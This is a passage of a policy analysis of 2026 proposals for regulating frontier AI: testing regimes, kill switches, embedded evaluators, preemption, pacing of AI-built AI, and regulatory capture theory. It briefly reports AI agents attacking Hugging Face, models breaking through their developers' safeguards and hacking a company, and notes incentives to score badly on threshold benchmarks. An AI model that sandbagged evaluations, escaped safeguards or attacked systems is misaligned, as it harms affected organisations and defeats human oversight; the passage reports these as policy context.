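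Some of the smaller provisions show how much Anthropic's position had changed since 2024. The 2026 framework protects employees and contractors who report serious dangers even when the company has broken no rule, a protection Anthropic opposed in its first SB 1047 letter. It also counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline for reporting incidents is still the 15 days Anthropic requested in 2024.

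The fines could be far larger than those in the state laws. Anthropic did not say what percentage of revenue they should be, but for a company with $50 billion in revenue, even 0.1% would be $50 million, or fifty times SB 53's maximum per violation. Anthropic said Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the framework, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. However, this requirement for preemption also refers to what Congress enacts, so a strong federal law that was not yet working could still create the gap that Khan described.

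### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. Industry would mostly fund a similar body for AI. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it operating before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

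Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Making nothing compulsory until the tests work answers part of Khan's criticism of OpenAI. But Hassabis did not say who would decide that they worked. If developers had a large say in that decision, they could keep the scheme voluntary for as long as they wanted.

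Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on benchmarks that the body would update regularly. This addresses a weakness of computing thresholds, since a developer may learn to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. But nobody would know whether the law covered a developer until it ran the benchmarks, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to score badly. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, which would help with companies that train their models to do well on known tests, but not with companies that want their models to score badly.

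Company funding is a more obvious difficulty. It would let the body pay the salaries that AI experts command, which Khan thought CAISI might struggle to do, but the companies would be paying their own examiner. They would also help it write the early tests. An independent majority on the board reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

Of the three testing plans, only his expressly gave its institution a role in coordinating a slowdown among developers. OpenAI wanted CAISI to inform the government about the pace of AI development, and Amodei didn't make pace his main subject until September. None of the three plans required developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have, although members of Congress introduced a bill for that purpose in July.

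Fortune (2026) lists endorsements of the plan from Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box, and Axios reported praise from Altman, Musk and Clark. Their support commits them to little, since the plan is only an outline and its first stage is voluntary. The White House seems to have taken it seriously, however. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say Bloomberg reported three days after the essay that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

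### Voluntary tests and improvised restrictions

Official policy at the time was much milder than any of the testing plans. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relied on developers to volunteer their models for government review. Amodei called it an incremental move in the right direction and asked for more. OpenAI also praised it, but wanted the review to become compulsory. The first stage of Hassabis's plan would have changed who did the testing more than whether companies had to accept it.

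In practice, the administration did not always leave the decision to the companies. Axios later reported that an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight in June. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July after tests and negotiations with the Commerce Department. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

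These events change how a legislator should interpret the companies' support for regulation. In 2024 a developer could compare a safety bill with having no binding rules, but by July 2026 it had to compare one with the risk that officials would block its model without warning, for reasons it could not predict. A company might well prefer a strict law with deadlines and a right of appeal to that risk, even if it did not think the law would make anyone safer. This preference better explains why the other executives were enthusiastic about Hassabis's plan than why he proposed it, since he had already been building support for it for months.

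### Zuckerberg's objection

Zuckerberg disagreed that a few carefully supervised companies would be safer than many competing ones. He found it "inherently problematic" to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). He argued that people and institutions with competing interests check each other, so the best protection was to give everyone access to powerful AI. He also expected AI to spread prosperity, health and freedom, as earlier inventions had (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

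Supporters of testing should take the point about power seriously, because a body that can keep a model off the market can favour some developers over others, and so can the officials who oversee it. Amodei shared this concern and wrote in his own essay that neither governments nor companies could safely be given complete control of AI. Anthropic's safeguards against political favouritism respond to the concern, though they protect developers better than they protect members of the public who want access to a model.

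Competition is a poor defence against some harms, however. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg never explained how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic, which nobody can correct through trial and error. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Such an accident could happen whether one company or a hundred had powerful models, and a hundred would have more chances to cause one.

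He mostly asked the government to help developers. Platformer lists faster approval of data centres, continued export controls on advanced chips, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's framework calls unauthorised distillation an attack and proposes that developers report it to the government. Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic, for example, sells access to the kind of model a competitor might want to copy.

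The two companies' interests differ in the same way over open-weight models. Hassabis wants these models tested like any others. Anthropic's text does not mention them, and its remedy, restricting a model already in use, could not recall copies people had downloaded. Open-weight models have to be tested before release, because afterwards the state has no remedy against the model itself. Khan found a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, because a developer cannot report incidents it cannot observe.

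### The "DMV for AI" and the protection of incumbents

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 18 August 2026). The DMV is the state office where Americans register cars and renew driving licences, and is notorious for its queues. In 2025, Ted Cruz had made nearly the same comparison about SB 1047.

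The serious argument behind the joke is that the public blames officials far more often for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful, so an agency with a veto tends to be slow. Delay would hurt an industry where a model can be out of date within months, and would keep new tools from the people who defend computer networks. Foreign developers would not have to wait before releasing models in their own countries. An agency with discretion could also punish a company for its politics, which matters more to a developer whose models have just been frozen overnight.

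Kahn replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is a reasonable example, though an aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a year of certification takes up a much smaller part of its life than it would for an AI model. A better answer to Sacks is that most of these plans would not require a licence. OpenAI's evaluator could not refuse a licence, and Anthropic's agency would act on specific violations, perhaps only through a court. The comparison best fits the later stage of Hassabis's plan, when every frontier model would have to pass before entering the market. Amodei is partly responsible for the label because he chose the FAA as his model.

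Sacks also criticised the FINRA-style proposals on the *All-In* podcast, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), which puts his remarks under the heading of regulatory capture. That charge is the more damaging one because, as Axios pointed out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Economists have long warned that established companies may welcome regulation for this reason.

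Amodei answered the charge in mid-August in one of his rare posts on X. The investor Gavin Baker had claimed on the same podcast that Amodei once said Anthropic might become the world's only private company, which Anthropic denied. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below set levels of revenue or spending and apply only to the most advanced models, and that they therefore slow the leading developers and leave room for smaller rivals.

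Anthropic's framework backs up what he says about the exemption. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt, however much computing power it used. A company above the threshold would be earning or spending enough that an evaluator's fee should not threaten its survival. OpenAI could not make this defence as easily, because it promises in its blueprint to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups but sets no threshold. Khan thought the blueprint's audits and evaluations could become a "tollbooth" for start-ups about to reach the frontier.

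But an exemption for small companies only partly addresses the charge. The leading developers could still help write the tests, and might choose ones that their own models and procedures already pass. Large rivals with different methods, such as Meta and xAI, would be most at risk, and they would be too big to qualify for any exemption based on revenue.

The exemption also creates a safety risk. Under Anthropic's rules, a small developer that found a cheap way to build a model as capable as Mythos could release it without any outside evaluation. Hassabis's benchmark rule would cover that developer, but it would also impose the full process on a company with few staff and little revenue. A legislator who adopts Anthropic's threshold accepts the safety risk to spare small companies that burden, and should probably let the agency apply the rules to a smaller developer when its model turns out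 to be dangerous.

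## Endorsements and demands for binding rules, September to December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, executives asked for binding rules more urgently than they had in the summer. OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements on 9 September and endorsed four California bills. Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and on 30 November he proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor. In October, however, Politico had reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill that contained much less than Amodei's November proposal.

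In the summer before these statements, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke through their developers' safeguards, according to Common Dreams (2026). Newsom's September order on AI safety, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

### OpenAI endorses four California bills

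In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned, even if the law was imperfect. Much of his proposal repeated OpenAI's June blueprint, but he went further by asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. He expected OpenAI to support federal bills that materially raised safety standards, but he named none.

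He endorsed specific state bills. SB 813 sets up a process for California to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets registration and independence rules for AI auditors. SB 1119 requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use. AB 1864 requires gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, which could stop someone from ordering the ingredients of a biological weapon.

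Only SB 1119 places much of its burden on companies like OpenAI, and Lehane wrote that it built on protections the company already offered. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate the assessors. Neither seems to require frontier developers to hire one, since Newsom later asked in his order whether the law should. The endorsements are therefore good evidence that OpenAI accepted outside assessment in principle, but weaker evidence that it would accept mandatory assessment in California. Lehane still preferred that Congress impose that requirement.

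The legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI could no longer influence their wording. It also had little time to influence Newsom. Lehane wrote on 9 September that the bills were on their way to the governor, and Newsom said in his 18 September order that he had signed the legislation on assessors and auditors "earlier this month". Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies these laws as SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom must therefore have signed both within about nine days of the endorsement.

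Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. Companies rarely admit so openly that they have reconsidered. Lehane would have helped legislators more by saying which bills he meant and what the company had disliked about them.

He was less candid about SB 53. He listed it among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but the company welcomed it only after Newsom had signed it.

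### Amodei's September essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he warned that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" in six months to a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised his plan as three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on technology exports.

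Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the argument and pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without committing xAI to anything. Hassabis had already suggested in July that his proposed standards body help coordinate a slowdown. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

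Altman's pledge could hurt OpenAI, because evaluators with that access might find problems the company would rather keep private. But a voluntary scheme lets the company choose the evaluators, set the terms and end the arrangement. President Trump saw no need for new rules. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that guardrails could cause the country to lose its lead over China.

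On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei noted that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. He welcomed it but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is a good argument for a law, and it applies equally to the promises Anthropic and OpenAI had made to admit evaluators.

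### Two answers to Newsom's kill switch question

Newsom's order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. He asked them about four ideas: placing independent assessors inside developers' offices, having outsiders verify the safety documents developers file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that this revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom asked only whether a kill switch would be feasible and effective, although NDTV Profit's headline said California had mandated one.

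Newsom used the executives' statements to justify the order, which lists "company leaders" among those who had called for a slower pace and invited stricter regulation. In 2024 he would have had to impose a shutdown requirement over the opposition of most large developers, but now he could present one as a response to their own warnings.

Anthropic answered on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. Anthropic proposed letting the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model temporarily once an independent evaluation had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The court could halt the model's release, its use inside the company or its further development. Anthropic also proposed "circuit breakers" that could isolate a problem in one agent, one customer's account or a whole model.

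OpenAI proposed that developers have a legal duty to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. It disliked the word "switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the case, a developer might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut its access to tools or the internet, or suspend a service. OpenAI wanted to divide the duties among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that deploy models, according to what each controls. This division is sensible, especially for open-weight models, which their developers often can't switch off.

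Anthropic's proposal would rarely hurt the company, but a suspension could take its best product off the market and stop its researchers from using the model. The company had experienced something similar in June, when Washington froze its models, though a court hearing with evidence would give it more protection than it had then. The proposal was still a real concession compared with August 2024, when Amodei had called court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach". The concession was limited because the proposal required a confirmed catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an order for any breach.

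OpenAI's proposal would require it to spend engineering time every year building the mechanisms, testing them and keeping them working as models change. The company had already done part of this work when it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its models after the summer. Using the mechanisms on a product that earns money would cost it more. If the developer decides when to use them, the state can only punish it afterwards for waiting too long. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made the related point in the Russian report that independent overseers should examine a developer's inaction as well as its actions.

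The two proposals are compatible. A suspension order works only if the developer can carry it out, and OpenAI's duties would provide the means. The four-expert panel behind the state's recommendations combined the two approaches. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the panel's report, which Newsom released on 18 November.

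| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Newsom's panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Attorney general can ask a court for a temporary suspension | Developers must build shutdown mechanisms and use them | State officials can order an immediate shutdown if the company refuses to act, and developers must show that they can shut models down |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of safety claims, with published results | A compliance audit every year, and separate technical assessments when serious risks arise | Licensed auditors test models |
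| Independence of assessors | A fund under state management pays them | Common standards, developed with a federal institute | The state can revoke licences and might assign the work itself |
| Incident reports | Wider definition | Wider definition | Wider reporting, within 48 hours instead of 15 days |
| AI that builds AI | No proposal reported | No proposal reported | State can limit it, and developers disclose the computing power they use for it |

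The panel went further than either company on stopping a model, because under its plan officials could act without first persuading a judge. Its position on paying and choosing assessors was close to Anthropic's. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing organisation METR, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic's fund was one of the company's more credible offers, because it would reduce that pressure and Anthropic would no longer choose its own assessor.

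Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who had co-led Newsom's earlier working group on frontier models, said he was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. His comment, as quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, doesn't mention the shutdown power, which leaves open whether Anthropic accepts one that bypasses the courts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to write "real shutdown authority into law".

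### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The day after Anthropic's answer to Newsom, Politico reported that the company was privately offering a draft bill to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

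The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

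Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) overstated the problem when it objected that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The threshold applied to blocking a model, not to the testing and disclosure duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) pointed out that no incident disclosed so far had caused damage on the scale the threshold described. But the test concerned the harm a model might do, so an attack that had caused little damage could still meet it if much worse was about to follow.

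Imminence would have been harder to prove than the size of the damage. A model that could help design a pathogen may be dangerous for months before anybody tries to use it. Anthropic replied that it had taken the threshold from California law. SB 53 does use the same numbers, but it uses them to define the risks a developer has to plan for, and that planning has to happen long before the risks are imminent.

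The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Those rules make up most of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. In June, Amodei and Anthropic had opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. The draft does not seem to have met that test. One option in the framework let an agency act on a finding of significant catastrophic risk without having to show that the harm was imminent.

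Anthropic's federal draft was also hard to reconcile with what the company had just told Newsom. In California, it wanted a state-managed fund to pay evaluators, while the federal draft let developers pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Its proposal for the attorney general relied on independent evaluations under state law, which the federal draft would have displaced. Different teams may have written the two documents for different audiences, but California legislators would want to know which one the company preferred.

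thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a post in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics of the draft bill. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's ideas about pace were too new to put into legal language. He said a judge was needed because the power to halt a model was substantial and officials could abuse it. He promised clearer wording on the states' role, thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk threshold, and said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. He pointed out that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which thezvi, otherwise a harsh critic, called a big improvement.

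The closest comparison is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill. The draft gave the government almost no power to write further rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency. Bullock thought there could be an honest reason for both limits, because a president who disliked a company could abuse those powers. The draft gave auditors better access to information than the House bill did, but he expected a bill written after the summer's incidents to go further than one written before them.

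### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay on pace appeared on 30 November, the month in which Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest list:

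- Developers would assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit developers. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every developer would admit embedded evaluators.
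- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The wait would give human researchers time to study a new model before it influenced the next one.

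The limit is fairly loose. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last, although the safety standards in the fifth principle might. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. These numbers support his criticism, unless the agency often used its power to extend the wait.

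A legislature would also have to define which models are much more capable than their predecessors, or developers could avoid the wait by improving models in small steps. It would need to define what counts as improving the next model, too. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait during which staff can still use the new model for safety and security research if they have found it safe to use internally. Such research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable.

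Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wanted the law to impose. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, whereas a law would delay them all, so the shorter trial is not hypocritical. But nobody has yet tested the proposed rule at full length. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a major competitive setback, although a developer could still sell the new model and do research with older ones in the meantime.

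His November principles differ from Anthropic's draft bill on almost every point that critics had attacked.

| Subject | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the government can block a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's capabilities |
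| Who can block it | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The authorities, under a clear procedure |
| Evaluators | Review the developer periodically | Work inside the developer |
| AI that builds AI | No waiting period | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Can be stricter than federal law in many areas |
| Liability for harm | Kept | Kept, even for companies that follow the rules |

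Bullock agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He wrote that the company had backed only one federal bill, its own draft, which did none of the things Amodei was now recommending. That was too hard on the draft, which did provide for independent evaluation and which Bullock had called reasonable six weeks earlier. But he suggested a fair test, which is for somebody to write the bill that the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei had promised to make advocating for the principles one of his top priorities.

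According to news reports, Amodei endorsed three bills that day, all on exports. One would require closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad, another would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and a third would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. He argued that holding China back would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. OpenAI backed the same three bills. The direct burden would fall mostly on chip companies and Chinese developers, so these endorsements show little about what burdens Anthropic or OpenAI would accept for itself.

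### Altman and Brockman's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei. It argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding, and it therefore called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

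They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is harder to fake than many tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that it is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A legal threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model that such techniques had made dangerous.

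At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that a company had respected it, or what would happen if it had not. They also gave governments no specific role and wrote about common standards that developers would set together. This need not contradict Lehane's request for mandatory rules, since he had said that industry standards should complement federal ones. But Altman and Brockman's essay gave legislators less guidance than Lehane's post did.

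Their best argument for common standards came from OpenAI's experience. In September the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were being as careful. Amodei objected to relying on voluntary commitments because a private agreement would help only while everybody kept to it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

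### How Congress is using the statements

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, gave the most direct response in Congress. On 30 November he wrote that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and promoted the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

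Casar used Amodei's warnings to support a measure Amodei rejects. Altman's essay arguably suits Casar better, because it also proposes a limit on how intelligent AI may become, though his could rise. Both limits would require a way to measure when a system had passed them. Models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so a court applying the ban would have to decide which abilities counted.

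Republican leaders can make more use of the companies' demand for speed. On 22 November Obernolte said that Congress could still pass the Great American AI Act before the end of the year, according to Townhall (2026). Lehane had urged Congress to act before it adjourned and to accept an imperfect law. Supporters of the Act can quote him, though he did not endorse it.

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, which critics found hard to distinguish from abolishing them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors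 every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost about $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

For those three years the largest developers could therefore face heavier duties than they do under SB 53. The audit and transparency duties would expire along with the preemption unless Congress renewed them. The more serious loss would be the laws that states have not yet passed. California probably could not adopt its panel's recommendation to limit the use of AI to build AI, because that is a rule about development. Opponents of the preemption clause can quote Amodei, who wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, but supporters of the clause can just as easily cite Anthropic's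 October draft.

Congress has other texts to choose from, including the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Business Times reported that large Democratic gains in the November elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Democrats have mostly resisted weakening state laws, so a company that wants preemption has a reason to seek a bill before the new Congress meets in January, while one that wants a federal minimum may do better after that.

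In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of 20 organisations asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. The coalition called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward, but one that went only as far as the companies allowed. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Amodei's November principles come close to all three requests, but Altman and Brockman's essay does not, because it leaves the first standards to developers.

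Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, a problem that government standards would not solve by themselves. They said case-by-case approval could therefore make companies look safe when they had not shown that they were. This objection is stronger for loss of control than for cyberattacks, where testers can observe whether a model breaks into a system.

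The National Governors Association published its own principles on 22 November, calling for independent evaluation of frontier models and reporting of serious incidents, and cautioning Congress against overriding state laws. But PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors would leave national and international risks to the federal government, while states would govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee. Catastrophic risks are national in scope, so this division might not protect SB 53 or the Illinois audits, and Obernolte could reasonably say that his bill follows it.

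## How much a chief executive's verdict tells a legislator

Newsom and Casar both used the executives' warnings to justify their own measures. An undecided legislator still needs to know how much a chief executive's opinion should change her assessment of a bill.

Chief executives know more than a committee's staff about what a legal duty would cost their companies, but they stand to gain or lose from it, and a legislator can't always tell which. A developer loses if it has to pay for tests it thinks useless, but may gain if its competitors find the same tests harder to afford.

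### What a biased expert can credibly say

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. They found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's does not report exactly what it knows, and at best gives a range that contains the truth.

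An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new duty could cost anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The legislator will soften the bill in proportion to the cost she expects, and the company wants her to act as if the cost were 10 points higher than it is. She cannot believe exact figures, because the company would inflate them all. But she can believe the words "low" and "high" if both sides understand that 30 is the dividing line. She then takes "low" to mean 15, the middle of the lower range, and "high" to mean 65, the middle of the upper range. A company whose true cost is 30 wants her to assume 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A company with a lower cost does better by saying "low", and one with a higher cost does better by saying "high".

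The legislator therefore learns a little from a biased company. If the company wanted her to overestimate the cost by 25 points or more, she would learn nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can tell her everything, while one whose interests are exactly opposed can tell her nothing useful. Frontier developers are usually between these extremes, since they want lower costs but don't want their models to cause a catastrophe.

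This may be why the European executives wrote of "disproportionate compliance costs" without giving a figure, although they may not have calculated one. In the model, the legislator also knows how biased the company is and in which direction, but a legislator considering a frontier safety bill often doesn't.

A legislator can learn more by asking for evidence she can check. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence is informative in those models, because a company that could prove its costs were high would want to do so. If a company offers no proof, the legislator has some reason to suspect that its costs are low. Companies may answer that such figures are trade secrets, but they could let an outside accountant confirm the total.

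### Why a company might want to be regulated

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation that works mainly for their own benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Part of his reasoning, which ProMarket (2021) traces to Mancur Olson, was that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers. The frontier AI industry is very compact, with roughly five leading developers.

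They also have an advantage in expertise. Khan warned in her notes on OpenAI's blueprint that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". She proposed using the ordinary procedure for federal rules, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone and gives reasons for each change.

According to another article in ProMarket, Stigler overclaimed. The AI industry's record supports that criticism, because large developers lobbied for the ten-year freeze on state laws and did not get it.

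In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related motive, which they called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, because it may then win their customers or charge higher prices. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators require far more easily than small innovators, and the financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. But Peltzman accepted that such rules may still do more good than harm. If a legislator finds that a bill would help Anthropic or OpenAI against smaller companies, she still has to weigh that drawback against the bill's benefits.

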